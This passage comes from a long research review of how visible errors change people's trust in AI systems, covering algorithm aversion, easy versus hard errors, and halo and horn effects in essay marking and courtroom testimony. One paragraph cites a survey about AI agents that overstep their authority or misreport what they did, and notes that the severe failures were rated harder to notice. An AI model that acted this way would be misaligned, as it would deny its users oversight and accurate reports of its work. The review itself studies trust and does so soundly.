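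Experts relied less on advice from the start. In a further experiment, 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public made forecasts, some of them geopolitical, with advice from an algorithm or from people. The professionals gave little weight to either source, and when the advice came from the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This matters for long reports because experts are the readers most likely to notice a wrong figure. If they already discount the work, an error may only confirm their inclination to ignore it, and they may lose more by ignoring it than a novice would.

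### How bad the mistake is, and compared with what

The models in the 2015 experiments made fairly large errors. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments that varied the size of the error, and the aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. A fuller account of the work, also titled *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, adds that participants did not abandon the AI when they learned that it and the human had made the same previous error. They turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they expected of an AI. The fuller account describes this as fairly rational updating about which forecaster is better.

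That doesn't fully explain the 2015 results, because many people chose not to use the model even when they thought it was the better forecaster. In Study 3b, people who had seen only the model's forecasts estimated that it missed by 5.8 ranks on average and that they would miss by 7.3, yet 56% of them bet on themselves. These estimates are group averages, so some individuals will have expected to beat the model, but there would have to be many of them to account for the 56%.

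The way people learned about the errors may account for some of the difference. Participants in the later experiments were told a forecaster's previous error, which is easy to compare with another forecaster's. Those in 2015 saw 10 or 15 errors one at a time and had to work out the average themselves, so a few bad ones could dominate what they remembered. A salient error in a report is more like the 2015 experiments, because the reader remembers the wrong revenue figure and has no summary of how accurate the other claims were. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

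The number of errors matters as well as their size. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found that the more often people had seen a diagram-drawing AI fail, the less money they offered to use it.

### The same mistake from a person and a machine

The forecasting studies compare a model with a human who made different, usually larger, mistakes. A cleaner test holds the mistake constant and changes only who made it. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two such studies, with 1,199 participants in total. In half the trials, the researchers told participants that humans had traditionally done the job, and in the other half that an algorithm had, as they explain in *As the status quo shifts we’re becoming more forgiving* (The Week, 2025). When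 humans were presented as the norm, participants judged identical errors more harshly if an algorithm had made them. Presenting the algorithm as the conventional choice helped to offset this bias.

If this carries over to reports, readers should penalize an AI's mistakes less as AI-written reports become common. But the participants judged the mistake itself, and a reader can judge an error harshly and still trust the rest of the report.

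Qin, Zhou and Zhong, in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, found the reverse pattern for emotions. In an experiment with 250 people, human errors drew stronger negative feelings than AI errors, whether minor or severe. This need not conflict with the other results, because people may be angrier at a colleague who could have done better and still be quicker to stop using a machine that makes mistakes.

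### What the reviews add

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the two literatures in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that pooled 163 studies comparing preferences for AI and for humans (MIT, *How we really judge AI*). People preferred AI, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

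AI can look capable of checking a company's revenue, and personal treatment hardly matters for that task, so the framework suggests that a reader would start out favourable to AI. A visible error could then weaken that preference by making the AI look less capable. This is an inference from the framework. The meta-analysis pools studies of preference in general, most of which provide little evidence about what happens between a first mistake and the next decision.

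Algorithm aversion also depends on how it is measured. According to the American Marketing Association's summary of another meta-analysis, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people strongly prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, as opposed to merely evaluating it. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions and did not systematically favour the human ones. The information they received about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers varied. Someone who only grades an AI-written report may therefore react differently from someone who has to invest based on it.

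### Mistakes by language models

An LLM, unlike a table of forecasts, can argue for its answer. Jones and colleagues had students take advice from chatbots that were always right, always wrong, or right in two of the first four conversations. When students learned the correct answer each time, 80% of those with the sometimes-right chatbot adopted its answer to the fifth question, compared with 95% for the always-right chatbot and 61% for the always-wrong one. Adoption was therefore about 15 percentage points lower after two known mistakes in four conversations than after none, and with groups of around 40 students, even that difference could be chance.

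In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the fifth question, which students had been unsure about, with one that each student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The chatbot then argued for the wrong answer. When students had feedback on the earlier questions, the always-right chatbot talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, and the always-wrong one 21%. A bad record therefore protected students much more when they were confident in their answer than when they were unsure. Without feedback, a bad record did not protect them. The always-right chatbot persuaded 38% and the always-wrong one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

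The same team also compared LLM advisers with human ones, who were other participants. This is the closest test of the 2015 asymmetry with current technology. People adopted the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%, so they showed no general aversion to the machine. But having always been right, rather than right half the time, helped the LLM more than the human, which means that a record with mistakes hurt the LLM more. Dietvorst and colleagues found roughly the same pattern with their statistical model, with higher trust at the start and a steeper fall after errors.

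These are short conversations about quiz questions. The main evidence on everyday use is the survey by Ryser and colleagues, in which 49% of ChatGPT users said hallucinations had not changed their trust and the rest reported a slight or significant drop. The researchers conclude that hallucinations do not produce blanket mistrust and that users adjust their trust to the context.

The 49% whose trust was unchanged are hard to interpret, because not everyone in the survey had knowingly encountered a hallucination. Only 68% said they had, while 18% said they had not and 14% weren't sure. If the trust figures cover the whole group, the share with unchanged trust among those who had encountered one could be anywhere from 25% to 72%, depending on how the others answered. Unchanged trust can also reflect opposite attitudes. One user had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and someone who already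 expected errors has no reason to change their mind after seeing one. Another might have noticed the error and not thought it mattered.

The survey also cannot show that trust became calibrated in the sense used here, because nobody measured how often ChatGPT's answers to these users were right. About 11% of users described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Low stakes do not make an answer more likely to be true, so this user seems to be using "trust" to mean reliance, that is, how much they would check the answer.

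### The limits of self-report

A few survey participants contradicted themselves, saying both that they always verified ChatGPT's output and that they relied on its summaries without checking. The researchers recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email. They asked about trust only once, so participants had to remember how they had felt before they first saw a hallucination. Anyone who had given up on ChatGPT after a bad answer had less reason to fill in a survey about using it. The researchers did not ask the five participants who had never used it, some of them out of mistrust, whether their trust had changed.

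The survey's own example of a hallucination also changed some of the answers, as at least two participants appear to have lost trust after seeing it. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another thought of the many texts AI had already summarised for them. These remarks are more relevant to the reader's problem than most of the experimental data, because one error led both people to question work they already had. However, the remarks come from only two people, who were reacting to an error in somebody else's output.

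Self-reports can understate or overstate how much people's behaviour changed. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen the model forecast mostly bet against it but afterwards rated it about level with the human, so their ratings understated how much they avoided it. The opposite happened in the experiment by Jones and colleagues without feedback, where students followed the always-wrong chatbot as readily as the always-right one but afterwards rated it as wrong more often. A user who reports a significant loss of trust may have stopped using ChatGPT or may have changed nothing, and only two participants in the survey said they had cut back on it as a supporting tool. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing such answers with chat logs, which would at least show whether people who say they lost trust went on to ask fewer questions.

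## Which errors cost the most trust

The easy-error hypothesis is that mistakes on tasks people find easy reduce trust the most. Most experiments on algorithm aversion varied the number or size of errors, but two errors of the same size can look very different to a reader. If an AI-written report misjudges how a court will rule on a patent, many lawyers might have made the same mistake. If the report adds three numbers incorrectly, the system has failed at something a ten-year-old can do, and the reader may doubt its patent analysis too.

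### Easy errors are easier to see

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested the hypothesis in 2006 with a target-detection task in which participants used an automated aid. In the first of two experiments, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, on either the difficult trials only or both kinds. In both experiments, people who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also lowered their threshold for reporting a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

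Similarly, a reader of a report might reject a complicated valuation because a total elsewhere is wrong, even though the valuation is where they most need help.

However, people are also more likely to notice an error on an easy item, and that alone could explain a larger loss of trust. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, had 225 people review the output of made-up classifiers, which labelled sentences from shopping requests as describing a jacket or a laptop. Some sentences were easy ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), some difficult and some impossible ("I am going to buy a new cheap one"). Three of the classifiers labelled the same 30 sentences, and each made eight errors, all on one type of sentence. Nobody told the participants which labels were wrong. They accepted or rejected each label, and at the end they estimated how many had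 been right.

All three classifiers were 73% accurate, but the average estimate of their accuracy was 66% when the errors were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones. The table shows these results as numbers of labels out of 30.

| Where the eight errors were | Labels that participants rejected | Errors that participants estimated |
|---|---|---|
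| Easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Impossible sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Participants rejected almost all the easy errors but at most about half of the difficult ones. Some explained that they agreed with the label when in doubt. Participants rejected 6.6 more labels when the errors were on easy sentences than when they were on impossible ones, but they estimated only 3.6 more errors. They therefore gave no sign of penalising easy errors for being easy, beyond noticing more of them.

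### Judging AI by what people find hard

To test whether a known error reduces trust more when the task is easy, researchers have to tell participants which answers are wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) did this with school mathematics in *Human Learning about AI*. They suspected that people "project" human difficulty onto AI, assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Among people, failing an easy task is a strong sign of low ability. For example, a student who can't add fractions probably can't solve equations either. The same inference can mislead if an AI's failures follow a different pattern.

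Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. Adults got 67% of them right on average, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem didn't predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. But the 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

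In the next part, 809 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one hard problem, learned that it had solved or failed a different one, and then revised their estimate. As the hypothesis predicts, estimates fell further when the failed problem was easy. Dreyfuss and Raux's regression implies a difference of about five percentage points between the easy failed problems, which about 9% of people got wrong, and the hard ones, which 77% got wrong. The corresponding difference for successes was about 13 points, so a problem's difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT solved it than when it failed.

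Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, which may have weakened the effect of easy failures. An easy failure may suggest lower ability overall, but a failure on another hard problem is more relevant to the prediction because the problems are more similar. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that these two effects partly cancelled out.

Someone who ranks an AI on a single scale of ability has little reason to use it for some tasks and not others. In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between an AI and a human for two types of problem. The AI was right 66% of the time on both types, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easy type and 23% on the hard type, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of those who saw a human-like AI called Morgan chose it for both types, compared with 15% of those who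 saw the same AI presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group, but an earlier, larger sample did not show this difference in how many chose the best policy.

These participants relied on the AI too much, but the same reasoning could lead a reader to discard too much of a report. A reader who assumes the AI is equally good at every part would take a wrong total as evidence against the legal analysis as well as the other totals.

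### Two useless answers about a car seat

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a set of human-checked answers, so it typically fails by giving a sound answer to the wrong question. When parents asked which brand of car seat to buy, one wrong answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and another discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

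The researchers found five such pairs in real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to misunderstand the question in one way than in the other. In the experiment, 905 current or expectant parents each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable mistakes for 451 of them and the odder ones for the other 454.

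The odder mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones, and lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen odd ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) had used Dewey.

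Since the answers were equally useless, the difference probably came from what parents inferred about Dewey. The researchers measured what parents thought of Dewey in general and whether they went on to use it, but not whether the odd mistakes made them doubt the three useful answers they had just read. Doubt about those earlier answers would be closer to the problem a reader faces halfway through a report.

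Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents inferred too much, because users rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful. That shows a good system can make odd mistakes, but such mistakes could still be more common in bad systems, and would then be a reason for doubt. The researchers decline to call projection a bias. Users know little about how an AI works, so it is natural for them to guess at first that it performs as a human would.

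### No clear difference in what people would pay

Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same pattern with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense for participants to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

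Mean bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But the difference between mean bids after easy failures ($0.23) and hard ones ($0.25) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

This is weak evidence that the type of failure doesn't matter. Given the standard error of about one cent, easy failures could have reduced bids by up to about three cents more than hard ones, which is as much as the drop from one failure to three. Bids also changed little in response to failures of any kind. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, the value of the chance to use it would have fallen by 20 cents as failures increased, from 45 to 35 to 25, but bids fell by only six. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have expected a different success rate, but a measure that changes this little with the number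 of failures could miss an effect of their type.

Before and after the experiment, the same participants also rated how much AI helps them, for example by making them more productive. Easy failures lowered these ratings more than hard ones did (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues therefore suggest that the type of failure may affect what people believe about a tool without affecting what they will pay for it. That would be another case of trust changing more than reliance, although in the parenting experiment the type of mistake affected both.

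The tasks also differed less in difficulty. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a branch. Most adults could draw either, but only a minority could solve the hard mathematics problems. So failing on the three-box diagram may not make a tool seem much less capable than failing on the seven-box one.

Participants could also see where the tool failed, because the diagrams appeared in order of complexity. Anthis and colleagues propose that people react to whether a tool's failures match their expectations and to how clearly they can see the pattern. A tool that fails only on simple diagrams is odd but predictable, and its user can draw the simple ones by hand. Someone who learned this pattern should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and an average over both would hide the change. The participants who learned of a single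 failure by ChatGPT had no pattern to learn, and neither does a reader who has found one wrong total in a report.

How hard a failed task is for humans may matter more to people who know less about AI. Among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw it fail at five easy tasks bid significantly less than those who saw it fail at five hard ones. Participants who read or watch such material more often showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs further testing.

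### From one answer to another question

The reader also has to decide which other claims to doubt. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people use an LLM's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

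In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs produced no change in belief. The researchers then looked for pairs more likely to change people's minds, so their full set of 18,972 examples contains more changes than random pairs would.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey data to predict when a belief would change. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, it predicted an average 46% chance of a change when the first answer was wrong and 32% when it was right. The survey responses show a similar pattern, but both figures may be too high for random pairs because the training data over-represented pairs that change beliefs. Neither figure measures how much people changed their estimates.

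The survey offers slight evidence that doubt spreads across subjects more easily than confidence does. Vafa and colleagues also tested a simple model that predicted changes in belief using only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 after right answers but only 0.56 after wrong ones. Right answers seem to have made people more confident mainly about similar questions, while the effect of wrong answers seems to have depended less on the subject. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a right answer was not. The test used only 492 pairs of questions, mostly ones that the researchers expected to produce either a clear change or none.

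These results apply best to claims that a reader sees as related. Claims in one report usually share a subject, and the reader knows that one system wrote them all, so doubt from one error probably spreads further than it did between random questions. A wrong profit margin will make most readers doubt the other margins. But the participants had seen only one answer from the LLM, while a reader on page 30 of a report has read dozens of claims that looked fine. Vafa and colleagues did not test how people combine several answers.

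An error in one claim can also be a poor guide to whether other claims on the same subject are wrong. One LLM in the study correctly tracked which positions the members of a football team were playing, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes generative AI's imperfections as often local and opaque, so a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well. If the wrong margin came from an outdated filing, the list of directors from the same filing may be wrong too, while margins from other sources are fine. A reader who generalises by subject would then doubt the correct margins and overlook the possible error in the list of directors.

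### Why a failure outweighs a success

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people said which of two pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with an automated aid's advice. After each of 40 decisions, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Average trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after right advice and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found that a fault-diagnosis aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did.

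Researchers call this negativity bias, but a rational person would show it too. Someone who expects the aid to be right 80% of the time expects four successes for each failure, so one failure should lower their estimate about four times as far as one success raises it. Similarly, in the earlier example of careful and careless reports, one wrong claim counted for as much as about 14 correct ones.

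In the experiment, trust fell about three times as much after an error as it rose after a correct answer. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A trust rating is not a probability, so the comparison is rough. Still, a reader whose trust rises slowly over 20 correct claims and then drops sharply after one wrong claim may be reasoning well.

The effect of an error's outcome on trust is harder to justify. Some participants had picked the right picture before the aid gave wrong advice. Their trust fell by 3.7 points when they kept their answer and by 5.0 when they switched to the wrong picture (p = 0.01). The aid made the same kind of error in both cases, but the error did harm only in the second. Participants chose whether to switch, so the two sets of trials may also have differed in other ways, such as how sure people were at the start.

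Two readers might find the same wrong revenue figure in a report, one at their desk and the other only after showing it to the board. The second reader has more reason to be angry and to check the next report before a meeting, but no more reason to think that the other 99 claims are wrong.

People might also lose more trust when they could have done the task without help. In the experiment, when wrong advice led to a wrong final answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person had been right alone and by 4.2 if they had been wrong too. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so it is at best weak evidence that people resent an aid for failing at something they can do themselves.

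### Early and late errors

An error on page 2 might reduce trust more than the same error on page 48, because it shapes how the reader sees everything in between. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested the effect of order with a simulated system that identified insects and spiders in photographs. All participants saw the same 40 photographs, of which the system named 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. One group saw all the correct names first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology, and the rest were novices.

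The order in which the errors appeared made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They trusted the system too much in both groups, probably because they couldn't tell which names were wrong. Among the people who knew insects, those who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and hardly raised it. Only eight of the 27 said afterwards that their trust had increased. One noticed that the system had improved but said by then "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

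Experienced participants who saw the errors first also had lower average trust over the whole session than those who saw correct names first, but the comparison is unfair because the errors-first group had seen a worse record until the last photograph. Participants' final estimates of the system's accuracy are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Among experienced participants, the errors-first group still gave lower estimates.

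A report is unlikely to open with 21 errors in a row, so one early error should have a much smaller effect. A reader can also go back to earlier pages, which these participants had little reason to do. The contrast with novices may apply better to reports, since an early error can create a bad first impression only if the reader recognises it. A specialist and a newcomer could therefore finish the same report with very different opinions of it.

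### Noticeable errors and revealing errors

In most of these experiments, the researchers either told participants about the errors or made some of them easy to spot. In ordinary use, the errors people notice may be the less serious ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways AI agents depart from what users expect, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. Participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, and failures they had experienced as easier to notice than ones they only considered plausible. These ratings are opinions about described scenarios, so they don't measure how often people miss such failures.

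Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some of those users may have noticed and said nothing. When the researchers replaced the original responses with ones from three newer models, they found far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense.

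An error can be easy to notice but reveal little about the quality of a report, or be hard to notice and reveal a lot. Suppose a report on a software company gives the finance director's name as Katherine Olsen when it is Kathryn Olson. Anyone who knows her sees the mistake at once. The report also states that 6% of customers cancelled last year, because the AI system divided 600 cancellations by 10,000 registered accounts. Only 4,000 of those accounts belong to paying customers, so the true rate is 15%. Both 600 and 10,000 are correct, and 6% looks plausible, so a reader has to ask what the 6% is a percentage of to find the error.

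The easy-error hypothesis predicts that the wrong name will reduce trust more than the wrong denominator, since anyone can copy a name correctly. But if the name is only misspelled, no other claim depends on it. The wrong denominator suggests that the system confused accounts with customers, which could affect every per-customer figure. If revenue was $2 million, the report would give $200 per customer instead of $500, and any comparison of that figure with a competitor's would also be wrong.

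The cause of each error could reverse this. The system may have confused the director with a real Katherine Olsen at another company. The director's career history and shareholdings would then be suspect too, and the reader can test this by checking one of the director's previous jobs. If the company's own filing counts every registered account as a customer, the system copied the denominator from its source, and the mistake is weaker evidence of carelessness elsewhere. The reader can check how the filing defines a customer.

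## Halo and horn effects: how one flaw colours the rest

A reader who sees that a report misspells the finance director's name may also think less of its analysis, even though they could judge the analysis directly. This is a horn effect, in which one bad trait lowers the ratings of unrelated traits. In a halo effect, one good trait or a good overall impression raises the ratings of other traits. Early writers used "halo" for both. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, describes judges who give people they like high ratings on all favourable abilities and people they dislike low ratings on all of them.

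### What counts as a horn effect

Suppose three people rate two copies of a report from 1 to 10. The copies are identical except for several misspelled names in the second.

| Rater | Clean copy: names / analysis | Misspelled copy: names / analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grader | 6 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Rater with negativity bias | 9 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| Rater with a horn effect | 9 / 8 | 7 / 5 |

The first rater is a harsh grader who gives low marks with or without mistakes. The second gives a bad item more weight than a good one, but lowers the mark only for the part containing the mistake. The third shows the horn effect by lowering the mark for the analysis, even though the analysis is the same in both copies. Someone who saw only the ratings of the misspelled copy couldn't tell whether the first or the third rater showed the horn effect, since both gave its analysis a 5. To tell them apart, researchers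 need ratings of both a flawed and a clean version of the same work.

A horn effect is hard to distinguish from justified inference, because in both cases a flaw in one place lowers a judgement about another. The lower judgement is justified only as far as the flaw is evidence of the trait being rated. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of claims are wrong in reports that spell every name correctly, and 4% in reports that don't. A reader who sees a misspelled name would be justified in lowering their estimate of the share of correct claims from 98% to 96%. Lowering it to 80% would go 16 points further than the evidence supports.

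What the reader has already checked also matters. A misspelled name may be a reason to doubt a profit margin that nobody has verified, but not after the reader has recalculated the margin and found it correct.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguished a weak and a strong version of the effect. In the weak version, people use a general impression to guess at traits they know little about. In the strong version, the impression changes how they rate things they know enough about to judge independently. Doubting a report's 99 unchecked claims because its revenue figure is wrong resembles the weak version, and it can be reasonable, especially if the errors may share a cause. Judging the report's clear prose to be muddled because of that figure would be the strong version, which is unjustified because a wrong figure doesn't make the prose less clear.

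### The cadets and the instructor

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying ratings of military officers. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of his figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets on the Army's scale, intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated 0.67 on average with flying ability, a much more specialised skill.

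Thorndike concluded that the judges thought of a man as generally good or generally inferior, and let that feeling colour the separate ratings. Correlations alone can't prove this, because the more intelligent cadets may really have been better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson point out that ratings of different traits can agree because the raters have seen people accurately. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change the overall impression while keeping the traits the same.

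Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was warm in one, saying that he enjoyed discussion with his students, and cold in the other, saying that he set weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading". Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one interview, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

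The students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most of those who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and about half liked his accent. Most of those who saw the cold one found his appearance and mannerisms irritating, and the overwhelming majority found his accent irritating too. The test statistics in the paper imply gaps of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations on the three traits.

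The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so another 34 students watched the films without sound. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. This rules out smiling as the explanation, but silent films can't show whether he also spoke more harshly as the cold teacher, so the result for his accent is less certain. The experiment also had no neutral interview, so we can't tell how much of each gap came from warmth raising the ratings and how much came from coldness lowering them, which is the only part that would be a horn effect.

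The students didn't know this had happened. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for the instructor had influenced their ratings of his traits, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his traits had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview answered that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of those traits. Most students stuck to their denials when the researchers pressed them, and one insisted that she had judged his appearance "before he even began talking".

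A reader could make the same mistake about a report. They might sincerely say they rejected it for its weak analysis, when they only began to find the analysis weak after seeing the misspelled name. Asking for their reasons wouldn't reveal this. However, the students were rating a person, and they were reacting to seven minutes of coldness, which is much more than one slip.

### Spelling mistakes and marks for content

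Experiments on essay marking are closer to the reader's problem, because they vary the flaws in a piece of writing. Researchers usually take a student's essay, produce versions with the same content but different numbers of surface errors, and give them to teachers to mark. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reviews this research and calls such influences on the marks "presentation effects".

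The earliest experiments were about handwriting. In 1927, a researcher named James had teachers mark four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, the teachers marked them again with the handwriting reversed. The neater versions scored nine points higher.

Spelling has a similar effect, even when markers are told to ignore it. Scannell and Marshall in 1966, and Marshall again in 1967, asked people to mark a history essay on its content alone. Versions with more than three spelling errors per 100 words received lower marks than versions with three or fewer.

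In Kiel and Basel, 51 trainee English teachers each marked four essays by language learners, two strong and two weak. The researchers prepared two versions of each essay, one with about one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other with about seven. Six of the marking scales had nothing to do with spelling, yet the versions with more errors scored lower on five of them, including the scale for how well the student supported the argument. All five drops were statistically significant, which with 51 markers required a drop of at least 0.28 standard deviations (measured on the differences between each marker's own scores). Scores fell about as much for strong essays as for weak ones.

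Some of this may not be bias, since a marker who sees seven errors per 100 words, some of them in punctuation, has a fair reason to wonder about the student's grammar. But both versions made the same arguments, and the markers could read them, so the lower marks for supporting the argument fit the strong version of the effect.

These essays also contained far more errors than a typical AI-written report. Seven errors per 100 words is about 32 in a 450-word essay. At the threshold of three per 100 words, a 5,000-word report could contain 150 spelling errors before its marks for content fell. On this evidence, a single misspelled name should have very little effect. None of the experiments tested a single factual error like the wrong revenue figure. That error is a flaw in the content, so it would justify a lower mark for accuracy. The horn effect would be a lower mark for the writing or the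 structure.

Markers may be less forgiving of mistakes in a text that looks finished. Graham and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Arnold and others in which scorers gave the writers of handwritten essays the benefit of the doubt, but seemed to expect word-processed essays to be fully polished. AI-written reports nearly always look polished, so readers might judge mistakes in them more harshly. Polish can also produce a halo before any mistake appears. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that raters of model outputs can take fluent writing for truthful writing.

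In a second experiment with the same four essays, the researchers warned some of the trainee teachers that spelling errors can distort other marks, and those teachers' marks were less biased. So people who can't detect this bias in themselves may still be able to correct for it once warned.

In 1929, Sheppard described three ways a marker might react to a paper full of such flaws. The marker might read the whole paper and judge it less favourably, which is the horn effect the experiments measured. The marker might also stop partway and give it a low grade, or see the flaws at a glance and award whatever grade the student seemed to deserve, without reading the paper. The last two are forms of whole-output rejection, in which the marker never finds out whether the content was good.

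### False in one thing, false in everything

Lawyers have an old maxim about witnesses, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". Read literally, it makes the horn effect a rule, so that one false statement discredits everything else the witness said, whatever the subject.

Courts have rarely taken the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") to mean that any error discredits a witness's whole testimony. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), US Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story wrote that courts were bound to apply the maxim, but he was discussing witnesses who lie about a fact they could hardly be mistaken about, not witnesses who make an honest mistake.

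Modern American courts generally apply a weaker version of the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything". Under New York's standard jury instruction, jurors may disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness deliberately testified falsely about an important fact, but they may also accept whatever parts they believe.

With these limits, the maxim is close to a justified inference. A witness willing to lie under oath about one important matter may well be willing to lie about another, so the lie is a reason to doubt the rest of the testimony. An honestly misremembered date is a much weaker reason.

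Even the limited version has critics. In his treatise on the law of evidence, John Henry Wigmore called the maxim worthless. He thought it was bad psychology, since people who lie about one thing do not lie about everything. A driver who lies about where they were that evening to hide an affair may still be telling the truth about the colour of the traffic light. Wigmore also thought the optional version was useless, because jurors were already free to do what it allows. Judge Richard Posner objected in 2003 that witnesses fumble, misspeak and exaggerate so often that few trials would reach a judgment if every such lapse discredited the whole testimony.

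The maxim requires a deliberate falsehood, which makes it hard to apply to an AI-written report. A wrong revenue figure seldom comes with evidence of intent to deceive, so the best argument for the maxim is missing. The reader has to look for another link between the error and the remaining claims, such as a check that nobody carried out.

### Two expert declarations

In 2025, two American judges each had to decide what to do with an expert's sworn declaration after AI tools had put false citations into it. One rejected the whole declaration, and the other rejected one paragraph. Neither judge found that the expert had lied, so the modern version of the maxim would not have applied, and neither order mentions it.

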